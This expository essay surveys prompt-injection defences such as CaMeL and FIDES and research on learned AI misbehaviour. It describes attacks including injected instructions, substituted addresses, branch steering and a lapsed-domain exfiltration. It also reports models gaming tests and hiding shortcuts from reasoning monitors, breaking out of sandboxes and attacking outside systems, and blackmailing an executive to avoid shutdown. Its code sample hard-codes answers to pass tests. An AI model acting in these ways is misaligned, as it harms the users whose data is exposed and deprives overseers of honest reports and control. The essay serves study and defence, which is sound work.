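*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts between sources. A high-ranking message might forbid the model to reveal a PIN. Another model then wrote a lower-ranking message to extract the PIN, tried it out, and revised it if it failed. A short program checked each answer, which left less room for reward hacking than having another model judge it. Some tasks included a password that was not confidential, so that the model would not learn to refuse whenever it saw a password.

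Across 16 tests, the trained model respected the ranking 94.1% of the time on average, up from 84.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the figure rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so these attacks still succeeded about one time in eight. The training also helped against attacks it had not included, as the classifiers against jailbreaks did, but it made the model's ordinary answers slightly less popular.

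Willison (2025), the programmer who named prompt injection, writes in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers will look for the other 1%. OpenAI calls resistance to prompt injection "a hard, open problem".

Another objection, in Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), is that training fixes the ranking in advance, although the people who build an application know best which of its sources deserve trust. Red Hat, a software company, sees promise in a technique called ASIDE, which lets the application mark the data. A model turns each token into a list of numbers before processing it. For each token marked as data, ASIDE treats the list as a direction in space and rotates it. The word "delete" in an email therefore enters the model as different numbers from "delete"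 in the user's request.

ASIDE is the closest thing so far to a boundary between instructions and data inside the model, but the model still has to learn what the rotation means through further training. It may not respect that boundary every time, whereas a database always treats a value in a parameterised query as data.

Newer models resist familiar attacks well. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no outside defence. GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's goal in 36.1% of them, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none. The researchers warn against taking GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, because a large test in which attackers adapted their methods had found successful attacks against every leading model it covered. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reported that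 in June 2026 Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the security organisation OWASP, was still calling prompt injection an "unresolved problem".

### CaMeL, step by step

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind proposed CaMeL, a system that changes the program around the model and leaves the model unchanged. CaMeL extends a design that Willison published two years earlier, so he has some stake in its success.

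Suppose a user types "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The meeting notes contain Bob's email address and the name of the document, and somebody else may have tampered with them. CaMeL handles the request in five steps:

1. A privileged model reads the request and writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python. It never sees the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan and fetches the notes.
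3. A quarantined model reads the notes and returns an address and a document name. It has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything, whatever the notes contain.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Because the address came from the notes, it counts as untrusted if the notes do.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter compares the tags with a security policy. It sends the document if the policy allows this recipient to have it. Otherwise it blocks the email or asks the user.

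In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Find Bob's address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined_model("Which document did he want?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

If the notes contain a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, nothing happens, because the plan has no such step and the model that wrote it never read the notes. A cleverer attacker would instead replace Bob's address with their own. The plan would then run as written but send the document to the attacker. CaMeL's developers showed that Willison's earlier design had this weakness. CaMeL's tags and policy are meant to catch this substitution.

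Both attacks have counterparts in C programs. The hidden instruction tries to change which steps run, as a control-flow hijack does, while the false address changes only a value, as a data-only attack does. Researchers have borrowed the term control-flow integrity for what CaMeL's fixed plan provides. CaMeL's plan is much stricter than control-flow integrity for C, since the privileged model writes a new plan for each request. Protection against false values, however, still depends on the policy.

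### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks involving email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The benchmark hides attackers' instructions in the results that the agent's tools return. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) compare an unprotected GPT-4o agent with CaMeL. They use the results that CaMeL's developers published, which they could not fully reproduce. Attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against the unprotected agent and never against CaMeL. Without attacks, the unprotected agent completed 83.0% of the tasks and CaMeL completed 53.6%.

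CaMeL also needed about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. Using a small, cheap model for the quarantined reading can avoid some of this expense.

Under attack, however, the unprotected agent completed only 50.0% of its tasks, while CaMeL completed 54.5%. CaMeL's loss of usefulness therefore matters most to people who aren't being attacked, and they are also the least likely to accept it.

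A much simpler defence, a language model that removes suspicious text from tool results, also stopped every attack in this comparison and completed 74.1% of the tasks. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, who built this filter, took its success as evidence that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. Zero successful attacks is weak evidence of security by itself, since a better attack might get past the filter. CaMeL's zero is more convincing because its design prevents hidden instructions from adding a step to the plan.

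Later tests of CaMeL found larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with its policy checks switched on. Both papers present rival designs, and their figures are hard to compare with the original 53.6% because the models and settings differ.

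Better models may be able to complete some of the tasks that current models fail because of CaMeL. The privileged model has to write code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of that output, which is difficult. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that, on a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

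Better planning can't help with the remaining tasks. If a user asks an assistant to carry out the tasks listed in an email, the email has to determine what the assistant does, which the design forbids. *The LLMbda Calculus* quotes other researchers who found that many benchmark tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". A user can approve an exception, but the security guarantee then depends on the user's judgement.

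### Letting only numbers and fixed choices through

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the privileged model, which makes some jobs impossible. For example, an agent can't fix a bug if the privileged model may not learn what the bug report says. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) allows information through in forms too narrow to contain an instruction. The quarantined model may pass on whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a list the designer has approved, but not free text. The design also limits how many values the quarantined model can send, so that an attacker can't spell out a message in numbers.

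In a shopping agent, the quarantined model reads each customer review and scores it from 0 to 10 for relevance and for how strongly it supports the product. The privileged model sees only the median scores and the number of reviews. In a calendar agent, the quarantined model turns emails into a list of possible meeting times. In a bug-fixing agent, it returns the type of bug from a fixed list, along with file and line numbers.

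| Agent | Attacks that succeeded, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 31.7% → 0% | 21.8% → 22.4% |
| Calendar | 63.0% → 0% | 90.0% → 91.0% |
| Bug fixing | 98.9% → 0% | 68.3% → 45.0% |

The shopping and calendar agents performed no worse because they need only a few numbers or times. The agent that worked from bug reports fixed a third fewer bugs without the reports' explanations, which no fixed list can capture.

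The restriction works much like the special type that Google's database functions accept in place of ordinary text. It stops injected instructions but not false information. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that someone who floods a shop with false reviews can still raise a product's median score. Developers also have to design a suitable set of values for each application. The researchers' design for bug fixing took considerable testing, and Red Hat doubts that a general platform could supply such designs ready-made.

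### A safer system around an unsafe model

Unlike jailbreaks, prompt injection can be partly specified. Peters-Gill and colleagues define control-flow integrity for an agent as keeping its actions within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information. This rule is nearly as exact as requiring a program to stay within an array's bounds, and ordinary software can enforce it without judging what any text means.

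The quarantined model is no safer than before, because it may still follow instructions in the notes and return a false address or a misleading summary. CaMeL therefore resembles CHERIoT, which confines a faulty component, more than it resembles Rust, which prevents many of the faults. So a safe design may exist for the system around a model even if none exists for the model itself.

The guarantee can also fail when one protected agent passes data to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent delegated work to two others, each protected by CaMeL. They asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack, a workplace chat service, and hid an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outsider. The first agent included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the whole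 request as trusted and emailed the data. Rust has a similar weakness when a program passes a pointer to a C library.

The fix was to send the request and the data separately, much as in a parameterised query, and to have the interpreter reject any request that contained data from a tool. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL, and never when the request and data were sent separately.

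Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to protect. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write its whole plan before seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear. These plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four in AgentDojo. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

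An attacker could not add a step to such a plan but could influence which branch the agent took. Many plans include a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so an attacker can put a fake notice in an advertisement and get the agent to click through to a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. It resembles attacks that reuse a C program's own instructions. A policy is little help here, since a click at a certain point on the screen has no fixed meaning for a rule to refer to.

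Adding only part of the design to an existing agent may not help. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style check on the commands an agent ran, without the interpreter or the quarantined model, and found no measurable reduction in successful attacks. A model trained to resist injection did better. The result applies only to this partial version, but it suggests that training remains useful for agents that are impractical to rebuild.

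### Who writes the policies

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes FIDES, a related design that the company released in May as an experimental part of its toolkit for building agents. FIDES labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. In Microsoft's example, a stranger files a public bug report that contains a hidden instruction to read a file of secrets and post it as a comment. The agent may obey and read the file, but FIDES then blocks the comment because the agent has read private content.

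The labels can also name the people who may read something, which prevents leaks even without an attacker. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex's assistant reads an email from Priya containing sales figures and another from Marco, who is curious about them but not entitled to see them. A reply based on both emails may go only to people who could read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

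The assistant therefore can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

Somebody has to assign these labels and write the rules. FIDES treats an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, though Microsoft is considering a stricter default. Rust is strict by default, so a programmer who forgets to write `unsafe` gets an error, while a developer who forgets a FIDES label loses protection without noticing. Even a deliberate label can be wrong. Microsoft and GitHub label files from private code repositories as trusted, so if a company copies customers' bug reports into a private repository, strangers' text becomes trusted too.

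Rules also go out of date. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce that researchers disclosed in September 2025. They typed instructions into a web form for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, it sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was still on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations, but the domain's registration had lapsed and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

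O'Reilly still favours fixed rules over using a second model to judge whether an action looks dangerous, because an attacker may be able to deceive the second model too. A rule that blocks any invoice above $50,000 works even if an injection has completely deceived the agent, but it doesn't stop a false invoice for $5,000.

Exemptions weakened the proofs behind the security kernels of the 1980s, and exceptions may similarly weaken CaMeL's policies if users keep adding them to get their work done.

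### Approvals

When a policy blocks something the user wants, these systems can ask for permission. CaMeL's developers acknowledge the risk of "user fatigue", in which people who see too many requests start approving everything. Willison notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Microsoft writes that routine human approval "erodes vigilance".

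Asking the user for approval protects least against the false address in the meeting notes. The user just asked the assistant to send Bob a document, so a request to confirm an email to Bob looks normal. Clicking "yes" is reasonable unless the user knows Bob's address or the request shows that the address came from a file other people can edit.

Microsoft wants its approval messages to show where untrusted data came from and who would receive private information. It also plans to let agents see the labels and policies so they can avoid actions that need approval. For example, an agent could post a public comment before opening a private file, while the policy still allows the comment.

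## Misbehaviour that models learn in training

CaMeL and FIDES guard against text from outside. A model can also misbehave when nobody is attacking it, because of something it learned in training. In an early example from 2024, o1-preview went outside the limits of its hacking exercise. By 2026 models were doing similar things to real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other people's computers during security tests. The models had internet access because somebody had set up the test environment wrongly.

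### How a scoring error teaches a shortcut

Suppose developers use reinforcement learning to teach a model programming, and score its answers with automatic tests. Researchers call a task together with its scoring program an environment. In this one, the model has to write a function that gives the number of days in February for any year, and the tests try only 2023 and 2024. This answer passes:

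```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year == 2024:
        return 29
    return 28
```

It is wrong for 2028 and every other leap year, but it passes the same tests as a correct answer. Training therefore rewards both equally, which is a simple form of reward hacking.

On harder tasks, writing answers only to fit the tests can score better than honest work. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time, this shortcut always passes, and the model starts by taking it once in 100 attempts. If each round of training weights each kind of answer by how often it passes, the odds of a shortcut grow by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.67, per round. The model then takes the shortcut in 11% of attempts after five rounds, 63% after ten and more than 99% after twenty.

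Real training is messier, but in this calculation shortcuts die out only if they earn a reward less often than honest attempts do. If developers catch a fraction d of the shortcuts and give them no reward, shortcuts earn a reward 1 − d of the time. When honest attempts pass 60% of the time, developers therefore have to catch more than 40% of shortcuts. When tasks are so hard that honest attempts pass only 20% of the time, developers have to catch more than 80%. Developers tend to give stronger models harder tasks, which may partly explain why Anthropic, in its assessment of the incidents, expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

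The same process can teach a model to deceive. If the scorer reads the model's explanation and lowers the score for any shortcut the model admits to, the model can avoid the penalty by hiding the shortcut as well as by not taking it.

Training can also produce good conduct that appears only in familiar settings. If a model is trained to refuse harmful requests using only chat examples, it may learn to behave well everywhere or only in chats. Both rules fit the training examples, so developers can't tell which one it learned until they test it in another setting.

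### A training penalty that hid the shortcuts

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a small Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally been applied to this written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes them.

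During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of the answers that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. Anyone who looked only at the first figure would have thought the penalty was working. The share of hacks that the model did not mention also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks rose by 26% too, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the unmentioned ones increased from about 11 to about 46.

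In a comparable run where the scorer could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the silence. The penalty may not have caused the extra hacking, which ordinary training could have produced anyway.

Unlike a C program checked for memory errors with AddressSanitizer, a model adapts to whatever its developers use to score it. That is why Google avoids penalising what its models write in their reasoning.

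Even without such a penalty, written reasoning may be becoming less useful as a warning of misbehaviour. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now spends more of its time on tools for finding misbehaviour in a model's internal activity.

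### From cheating on tests to attacking computers

A model that writes answers to fit the tests mostly wastes a programmer's time. Researchers worry more that learning to cheat will change how a model behaves elsewhere. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice on other subjects and asserted that humans should be enslaved. Owain Evans, who directs the research group TruthfulAI, thinks stronger models are more vulnerable to this, according to a summary of a podcast interview by Qureshi (2026).

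In November 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic showed that learning to reward hack could also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They trained a model on documents that described ways to cheat, and then on real coding environments that Anthropic used for its own models. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code and cooperated with malicious users. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

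Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the scoring program is acceptable in this exercise. Inoculation prompting is a mitigation, like a guard page, because the model still learned to cheat but the cheating no longer spread into other misbehaviour. The cheating may have stopped spreading because the model was no longer practising breaking rules.

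*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment at a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew were hackable, to see what might happen if a developer made little effort to prevent cheating. In simulated hacking exercises, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole passwords and other credentials, and attacked outside companies' systems to get the answer key. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader.

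In one simulation, the model found notes from an earlier agent. That agent had considered uploading a malicious dataset to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but had stopped for ethical reasons. The model checked that the site appeared to be real and then attacked it.

The same model never made an unauthorised attack before it was trained on hackable environments. Qi, Wright and colleagues tentatively conclude that reward hacking plausibly contributed to the real incidents. Their model looked well behaved in ordinary audits because it misbehaved only where it could gain a score. They found no sign that it tried to preserve itself or sabotage research.

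*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a milder outcome. Its model learned to cheat and sometimes found new ways to do so, but showed little other misbehaviour beyond seeking success or reward where this was fairly easy. The Opus-sized model also pursued a high score without showing general ill will, but unlike this model, it would attack other people's computers to get one.

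### Teaching reasons instead of refusals

The most detailed evidence on whether repairs carry over comes from a different failure, blackmail. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model was processing a company's emails, which revealed that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

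Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, looked for the cause of the misbehaviour and tried several repairs, mostly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. They concluded that the models misbehaved mainly because nearly all of their safety training had consisted of chats without tools, so when a model had to act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned in pre-training, including stories about AI systems that turn on people. Consistent with this, Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

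The researchers first tried the obvious repair, which was to train on similar cases. They generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal unethically and kept only the replies in which it declined, but training on these had little effect. Training worked much better when the model also discussed its values before declining. The researchers added instructions to produce these replies, then removed the instructions before training so that the model would learn to reason this way unprompted.

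The most successful repair changed the situation so that a user, not the AI, faced the dilemma and asked for advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime.

| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text (million tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
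| Declining in similar scenarios | 30 | 15% |
| Declining in similar scenarios, with reasons | 30 | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | 1% |
| Advising users who face a dilemma | 3 | about 1% |

The last two rows look equally good, so a developer with only this test could not have chosen between them. In a separate automated audit of many other kinds of behaviour, the model trained to give advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like the test had not reduced misbehaviour. Kutasov and colleagues saw the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such scenarios. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

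Training on a success like Sonnet 4.5's is risky because it removes the warning but leaves much of the problem. In 1988, Spafford could say that nobody needed to worry about the specific attacks the Morris worm had used, but the cause of the buffer overflow remained. Sonnet 4.5's developers were in a similar position with blackmail.

The quality of the advice mattered more than its subject. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

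Researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AI characters who behave well. None of the stories was about blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which might have undone it. Even adding descriptions of unneeded tools to the model's chat exercises helped somewhat.

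These results are encouraging about one kind of failure, but Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating.

### How far repairs carry over

Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey and Kutasov both work at Anthropic, so they are probably describing similar models. Both could be right if most alignment training generalises poorly but a few methods do much better. The failed repairs in *Teaching Claude Why* support that view, as does the 19% blackmail rate that remained after training on documents and stories.

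Other experiments suggest that developers are learning which methods those are. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the behaviour their developers wanted before training them on examples of it. Two models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which documents came first. Examples alone therefore don't determine which rule a model learns, and training it on an explanation beforehand can influence the result.

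In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for fixes for ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best fixes also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each.

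This makes repairs much easier, but only for failures that someone has already identified and can measure. A repair for deception that carries over to a second deception test has also generalised less than one that carries over from giving advice to not blackmailing anyone. Qi, Wright and colleagues' model would have been a harder case, because ordinary audits didn't show that it needed repair.

### The five tests and the missing count

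Learned misbehaviour gives mixed results on the five tests for a design flaw. It has at least two causes that developers can address separately. Some reinforcement learning environments reward the wrong thing, and some safety training leaves out the situations in which a model will later work. Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* traced most of the safety-related behaviour of Google's Gemini models to pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, and little of it to reinforcement learning. If that holds for other models, repairing the environments would not be enough. Training on an imperfect stand-in for what people want is too general to count as a single underlying cause, because nearly all machine learning does it.

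Skilled people keep making the same mistakes. Anthropic had at least 80 hackable environments, and Google's engineers accidentally penalised models' written reasoning.

The table for Sonnet 4 shows that whether repairs carry over depends on the method. Some do, which is a hopeful difference from memory bugs, because a patch to a C program hardly ever prevents an unrelated bug.

Nobody can state exactly how a model should behave in every situation. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks how to set different prices for richer and poorer regions. A model could reasonably prioritise the business or fairness, and if its written principles don't settle which, it gets inconsistent signals in training. But some parts of good behaviour can be stated exactly. "Do not connect to any computer outside the test" is about as precise as an array bound, and ordinary software can enforce it. A correctly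 configured network would have prevented the three incidents Anthropic reported in July, whatever the models had learned.

The remaining test is whether the faults keep their share of the total while spending on them grows. There seems to be no figure for learned misbehaviour comparable to Microsoft's 70%. In October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended model actions, but the summary on its research page, *Alignment*, mentions examples and no total. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a register of AI incidents and hazards. One entry, *Anthropic's Claude AI Agents Surpass Humans in Alignment Research* (2026), covers a research experiment in which AI agents discovered ways to cheat. A total that included such experiments would rise whenever researchers ran more of them.

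Misbehaviour would be difficult to count even with better records. Microsoft could count each bug once, but a model's tendency to cheat has no single location and may show up in no conversations or in millions. Measuring how often a model cheats in tests doesn't solve the problem, because the rate depends on the scenario, and a test loses its value once developers have trained on similar cases. The nearest equivalent to Microsoft's figure would come from an outside body running a large, secret set of scenarios on every new model for years.

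### A recurring fault or a young method

Without such a count, people can interpret the same events in two ways. The gloomier one is that all these failures have one root cause, training on imperfect measures, and return with each new model. Anthropic attributed the incidents of summer 2026 partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, both of which it had already described in reports on earlier models. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four more kinds of failure, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud, in leading models a year after the blackmail results.

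The more hopeful interpretation is that developers have only recently begun to learn what to teach. Safety training designed for chats failed when models became agents. Developers found out why, and Claude models from Opus 4.5 onwards did far better in the blackmail test. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on the model trained to cheat, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed pretty well aligned, though he was still very worried about future ones.

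The hopeful interpretation fits blackmail better, and the gloomy one fits reward hacking. Blackmail came from something missing in the training, and once developers supplied it, the improvement lasted. Reward hacking comes from something the training rewards, so each new run with faulty environments can teach it again, much as new C code kept bringing new memory bugs. Memory bugs in Android declined when programmers added fewer new ones. Anthropic is similarly trying to repair or remove environments that encourage misbehaviour, but it has to find them first. No tool yet rejects faulty environments before training in the way that Rust's compiler rejects faulty borrows before a program runs.

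## Proposals for AI that is safe by design, and how fast they could spread

Nothing yet checks an AI model the way Rust's compiler checks a program. Researchers have proposed several approaches that could fill that role: proving that each action is safe, building a model that predicts but has no goals, building machines that stay uncertain about what people want, and removing the most dangerous material from training text. Only the last has clearly worked in ordinary language models with little downside, and it addresses only a few of the faults.

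### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of AI designs that come with a mathematical guarantee of safety. Its 17 authors, including Bengio, argue that testing can't give enough confidence, because attackers may find what the testers missed. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

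The guarantee needs three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification, or puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't, assuming the world model is right.

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian crossing. A parked van hides the crossing until the car is 12 metres away. The car's planning software proposes to continue at 10 metres per second, or 36 km/h.

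1. According to the world model, somebody may be on the crossing, the car takes half a second to react, and its brakes reduce its speed by at least 5 metres per second every second.
2. The specification requires the car to be able to stop before the crossing.
3. The verifier works out the longest distance the car might need to stop, which is 10 × 0.5 + 10²/(2 × 5) = 15 metres. That is more than 12, so it rejects the plan.

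The software then proposes 8 metres per second. The longest stopping distance is now 8 × 0.5 + 8²/(2 × 5) = 10.4 metres, and the verifier approves.

The verifier checks the plan, not the software that produced it, much as CaMeL's interpreter checks an agent's actions without trusting the model. Nobody has to understand why a neural network chose 10 metres per second. In principle, this covers more faults than any other proposal, because the verifier would reject a forbidden action whether it came from a jailbreak, a hidden instruction or a habit learned in training. The drawback in this example is a slower car. In general, the system can't take any action that it can't prove safe, including many that would have been harmless.

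The guarantee also depends on the world model being accurate. If the road is icy and the brakes slow the car by only 3 metres per second every second, the slower car needs 14.7 metres and can't stop in time, even though the proof contains no mistake. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want the car to check its assumptions as it drives and to have a simpler backup system. They also give a formula for the remaining doubt. If the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 in 10,000 and the proof covers 1,000 steps, that probability is at least about 90%.

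Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would cover everything people might want in every situation. The constitutions behind Anthropic's classifiers would be at level 2, a text in ordinary language that an AI system interprets. The car's stopping rule would be at level 3, a hand-written rule about one limited property. They rank verifiers separately, from 0 to 10. On that scale, fuzzing reaches level 4 or 5, and a strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

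Dalrymple directed a programme at ARIA, a British government research agency, to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI systems. In November 2025 the programme dropped its plan to invest in specialised AI systems because general models had improved faster than expected, according to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). It decided instead to expand its mathematical tools so that any capable AI could use them. The programme has since moved its applications mainly to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. It is now working on software, where exact specifications are easiest to write, and the general gatekeeper remains a proposal.

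### Bengio's Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose building a Scientist AI that explains the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories that might explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty.

The system could also act as a guardrail for an ordinary agent. Suppose an agent wants to delete a folder on a company's server. The Scientist AI gives a 90% probability to the theory that the folder contains only temporary files, in which case the chance of harm is 0.1%. It gives 10% to the theory that the folder contains the only copy of some customer records, in which case the chance is 60%. The overall chance of harm is

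0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.061

or about 6%. If the company allows at most 1%, the guardrail blocks the command. A system that considered only the likeliest theory would have approved it.

A model without goals would have no reason to blackmail an executive or attack a website for a better score. If training produced such a model, this would remove the cause of much learned misbehaviour. But somebody could turn the model into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. If the model were used as a guardrail for another agent, it would be only a mitigation, because that agent's faults would remain.

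Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop the idea. Scientist AI doesn't yet compete with the leading models, so it is hard to measure how much less capable its design makes it. Used alone, it would not do the work of agents, which is much of what companies now want from AI. Computing the exact probability of every theory takes far too much time, so Dalrymple and colleagues expect neural networks to approximate these probabilities. The approximation should improve with more computing.

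### Russell's machines that are uncertain about human aims

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, begin uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Researchers have modeled this as a game between a person and a machine. Both get the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it.

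A machine that is unsure what its user wants has a reason to ask. Suppose an assistant is considering whether to delete some old photographs. It estimates a 60% chance that its user wants this, which would be worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the user would hate it, which would be worth −10. Deleting them without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks, the user will agree only when the deletion is welcome, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average. Russell and his colleagues showed in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that the same reasoning gives a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

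The machine has no reason to ask the user if it becomes certain, and less reason if people make mistakes. If the user gives the right answer with probability p, asking is worth 10p − 4 points, which is better than acting at once only when p is above 0.6. A machine that estimated p to be below 0.6 would stop asking.

This design would address reward hacking, because the machine would treat a score as evidence of what people want and not as the goal. It would do less about jailbreaks, in which the user wants something harmful. The machine would also have to infer preferences from behaviour, and several preferences can explain the same behaviour. Somebody who always takes the stairs may enjoy the exercise or be afraid of lifts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even unlimited amounts of most kinds of data can't settle such questions.

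Working versions have been small. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues trained an assistant that helped people build houses in Minecraft without being told the plan. People finished in fewer actions with its help, so a machine can be useful even when it is uncertain about the goal. But building a Minecraft house is much simpler than the work people give to language models. A machine that often asks permission could also cause the user fatigue that CaMeL's developers worry about.

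Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, doubts that a few principles are the right foundation. In Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, he points out that countries rely on hundreds of thousands of pages of laws and on courts to interpret them. He wants AI systems to follow detailed specifications and, where the text is unclear, to judge as an ordinary jury would. An AI that reasoned only from human welfare might conclude that people would be better off under a benevolent dictatorship.

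### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the pre-training text, is much less ambitious. A jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never acquired, even from an open-weight model.

The best-known test of filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on filtered text, then tried to teach them the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of biological-threat material, more than ten times better than earlier defences. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

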